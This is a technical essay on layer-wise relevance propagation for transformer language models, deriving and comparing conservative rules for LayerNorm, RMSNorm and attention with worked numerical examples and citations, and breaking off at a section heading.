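# Conservative relevance propagation through transformer nonlinearities

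## Relevance, conservation and the parts of a transformer block

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It takes the number the network produced and passes it backward, layer by layer, until every input has a share of it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers, where the inputs are pixels and the shares form a heatmap. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) applied it to text. Fraunhofer HHI, one of the groups that developed the method, lists later extensions to recurrent networks and k-means clustering in its overview, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, proved harder because several of their operations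 stop the shares from adding up to the output, which the method depends on.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the small language model Phi-1.5 continues the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". To choose that word, the model first computes a raw score, the logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. Suppose, for illustration, that the logit for "Arctic" is 12. LRP assigns each token in the prompt (a word or a piece of one) a number for how much it contributed to that logit, and these numbers should add up to 12. A negative number means that the token counted against "Arctic".

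### Inside a transformer block

A transformer turns each token into a vector, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2 and 2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B. From then on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. The network is a stack of blocks, and each block contains two parts, an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which read the stream and add their outputs back to it. At the top, the logit for a word w is the dot product of the last position's final vector x with a fixed vector U_w that belongs to the word:

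logit_w = x · U_w = Σ_d x_d U_w,d

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, start from this formula. It is already a sum, so splitting the logit over the coordinates of x requires no theory. The next step down is harder because each coordinate of x depends on all the tokens.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can read from, by dot product, and divides each result by the square root of the key's length. The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and divides them by their total, which leaves positive weights that sum to 1. The output at that position is the average of the value vectors under those weights. In matrix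 form, with Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k), O = AV

Several such heads run side by side, each with its own matrices, and a final linear map merges their outputs.

The MLP works on each position separately. It applies a linear map, then a nonlinear activation function to each resulting number, then a second linear map. In many recent models, such as Llama, the MLP also multiplies the outputs of two parallel branches.

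Both parts need inputs of a steady size, which normalization layers provide. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply by a learned scale, and LayerNorm also adds a learned shift. GPT-2 and Llama normalize before each part of the block, while BERT normalizes after it.

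### What conservation demands, and what it leaves open

Relevance is the share of a chosen output score that a method assigns to a token, a neuron or some other component. Conservation is the requirement that the relevance leaving a layer equals the relevance that entered it. If it holds at every layer, the totals form a chain from the output f(x) down to the input:

f(x) = Σ R (top layer) = … = Σ R (first layer)

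Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints of this kind rather than by a particular algorithm, so many different rules qualify, including some useless ones. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes two. One divides the score equally among all pixels, and the other assigns the entire score to the first pixel. Both conserve relevance but explain nothing, so a rule must also follow what the network computed.

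There is little room for argument about how much each input contributes to a linear model's output. If f(x) = Σ w_i x_i + b, then input i contributes w_i x_i. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that this choice depends on both the model and the data, and that its sign is meaningful. The weight w_i alone, which is what a plain gradient returns here, has neither property because it is the same for every x.

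Because the backward pass moves layer by layer, it also assigns relevance to the components in between. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used this to rank the attention heads of translation models by their contribution to the top logit. In each layer, a few heads ranked far above the rest. In a separate pruning experiment on English–Russian translation, removing 38 of 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The heads with recognizable functions, many of them high in the LRP ranking, were pruned last. Achtibat and colleagues later showed that the LRP variant behind that ranking does not conserve relevance through the matrix product in attention. A ranking can evidently be useful even when relevance is not conserved, but it cannot then support a statement such as "this head supplied a third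 of the logit".

### The rule for linear layers

Most of a transformer's parameters sit in linear layers, where neuron j computes z_j = Σ_i z_i w_ij + b_j from the inputs z_i, the weights w_ij and a bias b_j. The basic LRP rule divides the relevance of neuron j in proportion to the terms of that sum, and each input then collects what it receives from all the neurons above it:

R_i = Σ_j (z_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

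A neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and no bias has terms 6 and −2, so its value is 4. If the layers above have assigned it a relevance of 2, the first input receives (6/4) × 2 = 3 and the second receives (−2/4) × 2 = −1. These shares sum to 2, so relevance is conserved. The first input receives more than the neuron's total relevance because the second input's term is negative.

Adding a bias of 1 raises the neuron's value to 5. The two inputs then receive 2.4 and −0.8, so their total falls to 1.6, and the missing 0.4 goes to the bias. In general, the inputs of neuron j receive a fraction 1 − b_j/z_j of its relevance. A bias with the opposite sign to z_j pushes that fraction above 1, so biases can add relevance as well as absorb it.

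Whether this counts as a loss depends partly on the definition. Achtibat and colleagues treat the bias as one more input, with a constant value of 1, and regard its relevance as preserved. Arras and colleagues say that the token relevances add up to the logit exactly only if one sets all the model's biases to zero, which they recommend as a test for bugs in an implementation. Arras and colleagues' stricter wording seems better for anyone who reads only the token scores, since those scores leave out the share that went to the biases.

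The rule has a weakness when large terms cancel. Let the two terms be 6 and −5.99. The neuron's value is 0.01, and a relevance of 2 turns into 1,200 for one input and −1,198 for the other. To prevent this, Bach and colleagues add a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j:

R_i = Σ_j (z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε sign(z_j))) R_j

With ε = 0.1, the two shares shrink to about 109 and −109. They sum to 0.18 instead of 2, so the stabilizer absorbs about nine tenths of the relevance. It acts like a bias added only during the explanation. Usually ε is tiny next to z_j, and the stabilizer's share is negligible.

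A residual addition needs no separate rule because it is a linear layer with two inputs, weights of 1 and no bias. If a coordinate of the stream holds 3 and a block adds 1 to it, three quarters of that coordinate's relevance continues down the stream and one quarter enters the block. If the block adds −2 instead, the new value is 1, so the stream receives three times the relevance and the block receives minus two times the relevance. The block reads its input from the same stream, so relevance that passes back through the block rejoins the part that bypassed it at the block's input.

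### Gradient×input as a relevance rule

A simpler attribution, from about the same time as LRP, multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. On linear layers this gradient×input gives exactly the shares of the basic rule. Write g_j for the derivative of the output f with respect to z_j, and define relevance as R_j = z_j g_j. Then:

g_i = Σ_j w_ij g_j (chain rule)

R_i = z_i g_i = Σ_j z_i w_ij g_j (definition of R_i)

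R_i = Σ_j (z_i w_ij / z_j) R_j (because g_j = R_j / z_j)

The neuron without a bias confirms it. Its derivative is 2/4 = 0.5, the derivatives at the inputs are 1.5 and −1, and multiplying by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 3 and −1 again. Arras and colleagues, who spell out this proof, add a practical point: the gradient version contains no division, so it needs no stabilizer. (Implementations exploit the equivalence by running an ordinary gradient pass on a slightly altered network.)

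Samek and colleagues warn that this equivalence also makes the basic rule pick up the gradient's noise in deep networks. They would reserve the rule for simple functions, such as the top layers of an image classifier.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, turned the equivalence into a diagnostic tool. The chain rule holds for any differentiable layer, linear or not, so gradient×input always implies some relevance rule. For a layer with inputs x_i and outputs y_j it is

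R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) (x_i / y_j) R(y_j)

One can therefore check each part of a network by comparing the total relevance at its output with the total at its inputs. A plain product does not conserve relevance. Suppose the network's output is y = x₁x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, so the relevance of y is 6. The derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 2. Multiplying each input by its derivative gives both inputs a relevance of 6, so the total doubles to 12.

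### Deep Taylor decomposition

The linear rule is easy to accept for linear layers, but choosing a rule for anything else needs a justification. Montavon and colleagues objected that the original LRP proposal had chosen its rules mostly on heuristic grounds, and they proposed deriving the rules from Taylor expansions. A first-order expansion approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus one term per input, which is the slope for that input times its distance from the reference point. Those terms can serve as the inputs' shares of the relevance.

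A single Taylor expansion of a whole network works poorly. It needs a reference point that is close to the input and gives an output of zero, and the search for one is slow and may fail. In a test on images of paired handwritten digits, where a small network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distractor, an expansion at the nearest such point lost much of the relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition instead makes a small expansion for each neuron and chains these together from the output back to the input.

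Achtibat and colleagues write the expansion in a form that suits transformers. Near a reference point, output j of any layer is

f_j(x) = Σ_i J_ji x_i + b̃_j

Here J_ji is the slope of output j with respect to input i at the reference point, and b̃_j is the constant part of the expansion plus the approximation error. Multiplying both sides by R_j / f_j(x) splits the relevance R_j between the inputs and this remainder. Input i receives J_ji x_i R_j / f_j(x), and the remainder receives the rest, as an ordinary bias would. For a linear layer, the slopes are the weights at any reference point and the remainder is the actual bias, so the split is the same as in the basic rule.

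For other layers, the reference point matters. Gradient×input corresponds to an expansion at the input itself. For the product of 2 and 3, this expansion gives two terms of 6 and a remainder of −6. The earlier test showed a surplus because it left out this remainder, which acts like a negative bias. Choosing a different reference point or treating the remainder differently gives a different rule. The repairs for transformers use this freedom, which also limits how far the theory can justify them. The proofs of Montavon and colleagues cover networks with a single layer of rectified units (which output zero for any negative input) and biases at or below zero. A transformer meets neither condition. Deep Taylor decomposition can still be used to build rules for transformers, but evidence that a given rule is good has to come from elsewhere.

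### Where a transformer is not linear

Three kinds of operation in the block fall outside the linear rule. Normalization divides a vector by a number that depends on the vector itself. Attention multiplies values by weights that the softmax computes from the tokens' queries and keys. The MLP applies nonlinear activation functions, and in gated designs it also multiplies two branches that both depend on the input. Ali and colleagues tested the first two and found that gradient×input breaks conservation in both. All three can be written as a signal times a gate that also changes with the input. The gate is a factor such as a normalization scale, an attention weight, or the ratio of an activation's output to its input.

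Norm-based decompositions must also handle these operations. They work forward through the network, splitting each hidden vector into contribution vectors, one per input token, and measuring each contribution by its length or a related distance. In their basic form, they therefore describe the make-up of a hidden vector rather than that of a particular logit.

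## Layer normalization: why gradients lose relevance and how a constant scale restores it

Under gradient×input, layer normalization destroys nearly all the relevance that reaches it. Ali and colleagues proved this as Proposition 3.2 of their paper, and the proof is short. LayerNorm takes the vector x of a single token, with N coordinates. Without its learned scale and shift, it computes

x̃_i = x_i − mean(x)

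y_i = x̃_i / s, with s = √(Var(x) + ε)

The constant ε, often 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, keeps the layer from dividing by zero. It is unrelated to the stabilizer in the LRP rule for linear layers, which is also written ε.

The notation in the original proof can mislead because Ali and colleagues describe N as the number of tokens in the sequence, which would mean averaging one coordinate across many tokens. The usual convention, which Rushing and Nanda (2024) state in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, is to take the standard deviation over the coordinates of one token's vector. The algebra is the same either way, but code that averaged over tokens would leak relevance from one token to another at every layer norm.

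### How much relevance survives

Subtracting the mean is a linear operation without a bias, so it conserves relevance. The loss occurs in the division. By the quotient rule,

∂y_j/∂x̃_i = δ_ij / s − x̃_i x̃_j / (N s³)

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The first term is the direct effect of a coordinate on its own output. The second is its effect through s, which rises when any coordinate moves away from the mean. To find the total relevance at the inputs, multiply each derivative by x̃_i and add over i. The squares x̃_i² add up to N·Var(x), so

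Σ_i x̃_i ∂y_j/∂x̃_i = x̃_j/s − x̃_j Var(x)/s³ = y_j · ε / (Var(x) + ε)

Every output coordinate passes down the same fraction of its relevance, which gives the proposition:

Σ_i R(x_i) = ε / (Var(x) + ε) · Σ_j R(y_j)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, one millionth of the relevance is left. (Achtibat and colleagues put the loss at 99% for these values, but the formula gives 99.9999%.)

Gradients lose relevance at LayerNorm because its output barely depends on the scale of its input. Doubling (4, 2, 0) to (8, 4, 0) doubles both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation, so the normalized vector stays almost the same. Gradient×input, summed over a vector's coordinates, measures how the output responds to scaling the whole vector. For LayerNorm, this sum is close to zero, and it would be exactly zero without ε.

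Ignoring ε, the vector (4, 2, 0) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1.633, so layer normalization maps it to (1.2247, 0, −1.2247). The first output, 1.2247, has derivatives of 0.102, −0.204 and 0.102 with respect to the three inputs. Multiplying these by the inputs gives relevances of 0.408, −0.408 and 0, which sum to 0 instead of 1.2247. A heatmap of these scores would look normal, but they don't divide the output among the inputs.

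### Holding the scale constant

Ali and colleagues repair this by treating s as a constant during the explanation. The forward pass still computes it from x, so the model's output does not change. In the PyTorch library this takes one call, detach(), which keeps a number's value and blocks the gradient through it. What remains is a linear layer with weights (δ_ij − 1/N)/s, and the basic rule for linear layers applies. The factor 1/s appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels:

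R(x_i) = Σ_j [ x_i (δ_ij − 1/N) / x̃_j ] R(y_j)

This is the LN-rule, which on its own improved on gradient×input in all nine datasets. In the example, the derivatives become 0.408, −0.204 and −0.204. The relevances are 1.633, −0.408 and 0, which sum to 1.2247.

The learned scale and shift need no new rule. The scale multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and leaves the shares unchanged. The shift is a bias and absorbs relevance like any other bias.

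### The derivation from a reference point at zero

Achtibat and colleagues call the constant scale a heuristic and aim to derive it from deep Taylor decomposition. They consider only the division, f_j(x) = x_j / g(x), where g is the standard deviation or the root mean square, and assume the mean is already zero. Expanding at the input, as in gradient×input, would leave almost everything in the remainder, so they expand around the zero vector.

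At zero, the derivative of output j with respect to any other input i disappears, because it contains x_j as a factor. Only the input's effect on its own output is left:

f_i(x) = x_i / g(0) + remainder

Each output now depends on one input. Dropping the remainder, or counting it as part of that input, sends all the relevance of y_i to x_i. This is the identity rule, R(x_i) = R(y_i), which conserves relevance exactly. Dropping the remainder is easier to defend here than for an operation with a built-in constant, because normalizing a zero vector returns zero.

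The derivation shows that the constant scale is one of the rules deep Taylor decomposition permits, but it is a weaker justification than it looks. With ε = 10⁻⁶ under the square root, g(0) is 0.001. In the running example, the first coordinate is 2 after centering, so the linear term of the expansion is 2,000, while the true output is 1.2247, which leaves a remainder of about −1,999. An expansion this far off doesn't describe how the layer behaves near the actual input, and the result depends on where one puts the remainder.

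Other choices within the same framework do worse. Achtibat and colleagues describe an earlier variant from a 2021 study of translation models by Voita, Sennrich and Titov. It expands at the input and divides the remainder equally among the inputs. For (4, 2, 0), each input then receives an extra 0.408, and the shares become 0.816, 0 and 0.408. The shares add up to the right total, but the third input has a relevance of 0.408 despite having a value of 0. The next linear layer down has to divide that relevance by a neuron value of zero, which makes the scores explode.

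### What to do with the mean

Applying the identity rule to normalization can mean two things, both of which conserve relevance. The first applies the rule only to the division and passes relevance through the mean subtraction with the linear rule. The second skips the whole layer and copies each output's relevance to the corresponding input. A third version detaches the mean along with the standard deviation, but it does not conserve relevance because the mean then acts as a bias.

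| Treatment of (4, 2, 0), explaining the first output | Input 4 | Input 2 | Input 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.408 | −0.408 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation constant (LN-rule) | 1.633 | −0.408 | 0 | 1.225 |
| Whole layer skipped | 1.225 | 0 | 0 | 1.225 |
| Standard deviation and mean constant | 2.449 | 0 | 0 | 2.449 |

Skipping the layer credits components that have no effect on its output. Suppose that one attention head wrote (2, 0, −2) into the stream and another wrote (2, 2, 2). The second head raised every coordinate by the same amount, so the mean subtraction removes its contribution completely. When the LN-rule's derivatives are used to explain the first output, the second head's relevance is 2 × (0.408 − 0.204 − 0.204) = 0, and the first head receives all of the 1.2247. Skipping the layer instead puts all the relevance on the first coordinate, to which both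 heads contributed 2, so each head gets half. Skipping also leads to division by zero again, because explaining the third output would assign a relevance of −1.2247 to an input of 0.

Published implementations mostly keep the mean subtraction. Ali and colleagues detach only the denominator, as do Arras and colleagues in their toolbox LRPx. *RelP* (2025), which uses LRP to estimate the effect of replacing internal activations, lists the same formula in its table of rules and gives relevance collapse as the reason. Achtibat and colleagues prescribe the equivalent by applying the identity rule to the division and the linear rule to the mean and the learned scale. Their software, LXT, replaces the normalization modules of each supported model with patched versions. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) list the supported models as Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT,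 GPT-2 and vision transformers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which applies the RelP rules, still uses the constant scale.

### RMSNorm and the position of the norm

RMSNorm does not subtract a mean, so there is no question of how to treat one, but the total relevance still collapses to zero. The proof is the same, with the mean square in place of the variance. For the input (4, 2, 0), the root mean square is 2.582 and the first output is 1.549. Multiplying the ordinary gradient of that output by the input assigns 0.310 and −0.310 to the first two inputs, which sum to zero. With the scale held constant, the first input gets the full 1.549 and the others get nothing, so the LN-rule and the identity rule coincide. In Llama and many other recent models, which use RMSNorm, the LN-rule therefore just copies each output's relevance to the corresponding input.

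The rule is also the same for pre-norm and post-norm models, but an uncorrected gradient loses relevance in different places. In a post-norm model such as BERT, the norm comes after each residual addition, so the residual stream and the block's output both pass through it, and the total relevance at each position drops to nearly zero at every norm. In a pre-norm model such as GPT-2, the stream bypasses the norms inside the blocks and passes only through the final norm, just before the logits.

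At that final norm, positive and negative relevance nearly cancel, so the total drops to almost zero. Further down, some relevance flows from the residual stream into each block, and almost none of it returns to the stream through the norm at the block's input. The total at the token embeddings is therefore roughly the negative of the sum of all the blocks' shares, so it can be large and can have the wrong sign.

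The placement of layer normalization also affects how many scales we have to treat as constant. In GPT-2, a head's output can reach the logits directly through a single norm, so that path needs only one constant scale. In BERT, the output has to pass through every later norm, and we have to treat each of those scales as constant too.

### What a constant scale hides

Although the LN-rule treats the scale as constant, it depends on everything in the stream, so removing one component changes the weight of all the others. Suppose two heads each write (2, 1, 0), for a sum of (4, 2, 0). The LN-rule gives each head 0.612, half of the first output coordinate of 1.2247. But removing either head leaves (2, 1, 0), which normalizes to the same vector as before, so neither head matters when judged by removal.

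Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) use such cases to argue for a constant scale in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. An ordinary gradient includes the compensation by the other components, so they argue that it underestimates the importance of each one. Holding the scale constant measures what a component contributes before the rescaling. The example of the two heads supports their view, since scores of zero for both would leave the output unexplained. Norm-based decompositions commonly rely on the same assumption.

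How large is the compensation in real models? Rushing and Nanda measured it by ablation, replacing the output of one attention head with its output on unrelated text. If the head is in the last layer and nothing else reacts, the logit of the correct next token changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

S and S′ are the scales before and after the ablation. DE is the head's direct effect, its contribution to the logit at the original scale, and ΔDE is the change in it. Holding the scale constant sets S/S′ to 1, which leaves only ΔDE. Small departures from 1 matter because S/S′ − 1 multiplies the entire logit. For example, if the logit is 15 and the ablation removes a head's direct effect of 0.5, a constant scale predicts a drop of 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the actual drop is 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21.

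The ratio tends to exceed 1. Rushing and Nanda chose one head in the small language model Pythia-160M because it shows the effect well, and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Ablating the head shrank the scale on 91% of these tokens, and on all of them when the ablation replaced the head's output with zeros. Their explanation is that a useful head tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector. Across several models, the change in scale made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They warn that this figure shows the direction of the effect more than its precise size, because it averages noisy ratios that they capped between 0 and 100%.

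Rushing and Nanda suspect that the compensation is a side effect of how ablations change the length of the residual stream. They suggest freezing LayerNorm during ablations, which holds its scale constant, as one way to keep the model closer to its normal operation.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error at the final norm more directly. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they compared the head's contribution to the correct token's logit at the stored scale with its true effect, which is the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and normalized again. The two differed by 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model while replacing its standard deviations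 with fixed numbers, one norm at a time. In that copy the error was zero, as a fixed scale guarantees. An error of 49% is large for the direct route from a head to the logits, which is the simplest part of the path, but it is not the error of a full LRP score, because LRP also counts the routes through later blocks.

It uses removal as its standard, but removal effects do not add up to the logit. In the two-head example, removing either head changes the logit by 0, so a method that has to divide 1.2247 between the heads cannot match the removal effects. The constant scale is therefore a sensible way to divide up a logit but a poor way to estimate how far the logit would fall without a given head.

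A second experiment by Baroni and colleagues counts against blaming the changing scale for other errors of gradient methods. They tested attribution patching, which uses an ordinary gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. On 480 prompts about who received an object, the estimates for the residual stream were no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm than in a fine-tuned model that kept it. The main errors in these estimates probably come from other nonlinearities.

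Holding the scale constant also hides the influence of components that act through it. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, whose large output weights affect all logits about equally. They make the model more or less confident by changing the length of the residual stream, which rescales every logit. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the loss rose in the original model but did not change in the version without LayerNorm. A constant scale removes the same effect from an explanation, so these neurons get almost no relevance for the difference between two logits, however much they shrank or widened it.

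The same applies to any component that lengthens the stream vector. In the GPT-2 Medium models with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in the third layer, so later LayerNorms at that position divide by a correspondingly larger number. The LN-rule uses the correct divisor but gives the third layer no relevance for weakening everything else in the vector.

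At the final norm, one can check this without rerunning the rest of the network by subtracting a component's output from the stream, normalizing again and comparing the new logit with the old one, as Baroni and colleagues did. At earlier norms, the new scale changes the input to later blocks, so finding the full effect takes another forward pass.

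## Attention with its weights held constant

In an attention layer, gradient×input counts the same token several times, adding its effect as a value to its effects on the attention weights as a key or a query. Each effect is real, but their sum generally differs from the output, which it should equal.

A head whose tokens are single numbers is enough to show this. Let the tokens be 1 and −1 and the query 1, and let each token serve as its own key and value. The scores are then 1 and −1, and the softmax turns them into weights of 0.881 and 0.119. The output is

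y = 0.881 × 1 + 0.119 × (−1) = 0.762

The tokens contribute 0.881 and −0.119 through their values. Gradient×input adds 0.210 to each token for its effect on the attention weights and assigns 0.420 to the query.

| Treatment | Token 1 | Token −1 | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 1.091 | 0.091 | 0.420 | 1.60 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0 | 0.762 |

The total of 1.60 exceeds the output by 0.84. The second token's relevance changes sign because moving the token further below zero makes its value more negative but also lowers its weight, and the drop in weight has the larger effect here.

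As with LayerNorm, the total measures how the output responds when all the inputs grow by the same proportion. If the tokens and the query all grow by 1%, the values grow by 1%, but the scores grow by about 2% because each is a product of two inputs. The output therefore rises by 0.0160 (1% of 1.60) instead of 0.0076.

### An excess of twice the covariance

Ali and colleagues give the general formula in Proposition 3.1. They write x_i for the tokens that a head reads from and x′_j for the token at the reading position j. (In self-attention, both come from the same sequence.) They leave out the value matrix, which one can treat as a separate linear layer. The head then computes

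q_ij = x_iᵀ W_K W_Qᵀ x′_j / √d_K

y_j = Σ_i p_ij x_i

where p_ij is the softmax of the scores q_ij over i. The total relevance under gradient×input is

Σ_i R(x_i) + Σ_j R(x′_j) = Σ_j R(y_j) + 2 Σ_j Cov_j(q, x)ᵀ ∂f/∂y_j

Cov_j is the covariance between the scores and the token vectors, with the attention weights at position j as the probabilities. In the scalar example, the scores and tokens are the same numbers, so the covariance is their variance, 1 − 0.762² = 0.42. The excess of 0.84 is twice this variance.

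The last term can also be negative, and then the layer loses relevance. The term is zero if all the scores are equal, and almost zero if one token has nearly all the weight. With a query of 5 instead of 1, the excess in the example falls to 0.002.

Proposition 3.1 assumes that the scores and the tokens are centered, meaning that both average to zero under the attention weights at every position. Taken literally, this is a drastic assumption. The weighted average of the tokens is the head's output, so a head that met the condition would output zero everywhere. Ali and colleagues say that the assumption mainly serves to simplify the equation, and in fact the result doesn't need it. Without centering, their proof arrives at two extra terms, one from the tokens and one from the queries:

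E_j[q (x − E_j[x])] and E_j[(q − E_j[q]) x]

Both equal E_j[qx] − E_j[q] E_j[x], which is the covariance. The scalar example is not centered either, since its scores and tokens both average 0.762. The proof assumes the scores have no bias terms, and a bias in the query projection would change the second term.

### The AH-rule

Ali and colleagues repair this by detaching the attention weights, as they do with the normalization scale. What remains is a linear layer from the tokens to the outputs, with p_ij in place of the learned weights and no bias. Applying the basic rule for linear layers to each coordinate gives the AH-rule (for "attention head"):

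R(x_i) = Σ_j [ x_i p_ij / Σ_i′ x_i′ p_i′j ] R(y_j)

In the example, holding the attention weights constant gives the tokens relevances of 0.881 and −0.119, which sum to the output. Achtibat and colleagues call the combination of this approach and the LN-rule CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

This linear layer is unusual only in that its weights change with the input. A different prompt produces a different attention matrix and so a different linear map. The explanation describes the map that the head applied to this prompt, but not how the head computed that map.

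A relevance score under this rule still differs from an attention weight. Token i receives relevance p_ij (x_i · g_j) from position j, where g_j is the derivative of the explained output with respect to y_j. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a dot product with g_j of 0.1 gets a relevance of 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a dot product of 5 gets 0.5, even though its weight is one ninth as large.

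The measured benefit of the AH-rule is small. In one test, Ali and colleagues started with an input of placeholder tokens, restored the original tokens from most to least relevant, and recorded the probability of the correct class as they did so. For molecules and images, they added the nodes of a graph instead. They scored each method by the area under this curve. On its own, the AH-rule beat gradient×input on six of nine datasets, tied on one and did slightly worse on two. Adding it to the LN-rule raised the score on all nine, but only by 0.001 to 0.015. On the movie reviews of SST-2, the LN-rule raised the score from 0.847 to 0.907, and adding the AH-rule raised it to 0.908.

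That is plausible given the algebra, since normalization destroys almost all the relevance, while the error in attention depends on a covariance that may be small. The choice of tasks may also matter, because most involve sentiment, emotion or hate speech, where a few strong words often determine the class. Such tasks are a weak test of whether a method credits tokens for directing attention.

### The precedent in LSTM gates

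Ali and colleagues based their justification for holding the attention weights constant on earlier work on LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sequence step by step. An LSTM multiplies signals by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from its inputs. Arras and colleagues point out in their 2025 comparison of decomposition methods that holding the attention weights constant is equivalent to the rule already used in LRP for products of gates and signals.

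Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed that rule. For a product z_j = z_g z_s of a gate and a signal, it sets

R_g = 0, R_s = R_j

The gate's value still matters, they argue, because it affects how much relevance reaches the product from above. Suppose a signal of 4 passes through a gate of 0.25, and the output changes by 2 for each unit of the product. The product is 1, so the signal receives a relevance of 2 and the gate receives none. If the gate were 0.5, the product would be 2 and the signal would receive 4.

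Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, call this rule "signal-take-all" and derive it from deep Taylor decomposition. They expand around the nearest point where the product of gate and signal is zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so at that point the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged. A Taylor expansion assigns no relevance to an unchanged input, so the signal receives all of it. The derivation is exact if the signal is linear or rectified, and approximate for the tanh function in standard LSTMs.

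The same argument can be made for attention, because softmax weights never reach zero either. But it treats the gate and the signal as if they could change independently, when a token's key and value come from the same vector.

The LSTM experiments support signal-take-all over rules that give the gate a share of the relevance. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained 50 one-cell LSTMs to add two numbers from a longer sequence, so each number's relevance should correlate with its value. Under signal-take-all, the correlation was above 0.999 for both numbers, and together they received 99.95% of the relevance. Splitting relevance equally between gate and signal gave correlations of 0.29 and 0.51, and the two numbers received only 54% of the relevance. Only signal-take-all and gradient×input passed the subtraction version of the test.

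In a second test, which deleted the most relevant words from movie reviews, gradient×input did worse than signal-take-all. The rules that shared relevance with the gate were hardly better than deleting words at random.

The arithmetic task, however, left out the markers that usually flag which numbers to add, and these inputs would have been the hardest for signal-take-all. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) explain that they removed the markers because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should get. A marker determines which numbers enter the sum but adds nothing to it.

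*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* includes such a case. In a simple game, an agent collects coins, which count toward the final reward only if it has already picked up a moneybag. The LSTM that predicted the reward had learned to store the moneybag event and use it to open the gate of a coin counter. Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. Both rules that sent relevance through the gate gave some to the moneybag.

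### Tokens that only direct attention

The AH-rule has the same limitation. It assigns no relevance to queries and keys, so a token that affects the output only by changing the attention weights receives none. In the scalar example, the query receives zero relevance even though it determines the sign and size of the output, which would be 0 if the query were 0 and −0.762 if the query were −1.

Returning to the ordinary gradient does not reliably solve this. With a query of 5, the first token has almost all the weight and the output is close to 1. Gradient×input then assigns the query a relevance below 0.001, because a small change in the query barely changes the weights. Yet setting the query to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

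Induction heads, which find an earlier position by matching and copy from it, are the standard case in language models. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example in which the first sentence of a prompt mentions an "Aunt Sally" and the second breaks off after the word "Aunt". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally".

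In simplified form, an earlier head copies information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", which marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", a later head matches this mark, attends to "Sally" and copies the name to the output. The AH-rule assigns all the relevance that passes through the later head to the value at "Sally". It assigns none to the match, or to either "Aunt" for its part in the match. The relevance still sums to the correct total, so a conservation check would not reveal the omission.

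Kamath and colleagues ran into this with attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features influence one another and also hold attention weights constant. Their earlier graph for this prompt had a strong direct link from "Sally" to the output "Sally", which they do not consider a useful explanation. To test the matching step, they removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys, but not the values, at "Sally" in the heads that did the copying. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

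The omission matters more in a multiple-choice question. When Kamath and colleagues asked for the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the old graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options. The model did copy that letter, but it copied B rather than another letter because features at "1945" marked that option as correct, and these features acted through the keys. The letter's relevance therefore doesn't show whether the model had learned the date.

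### What the head moved, given where it read

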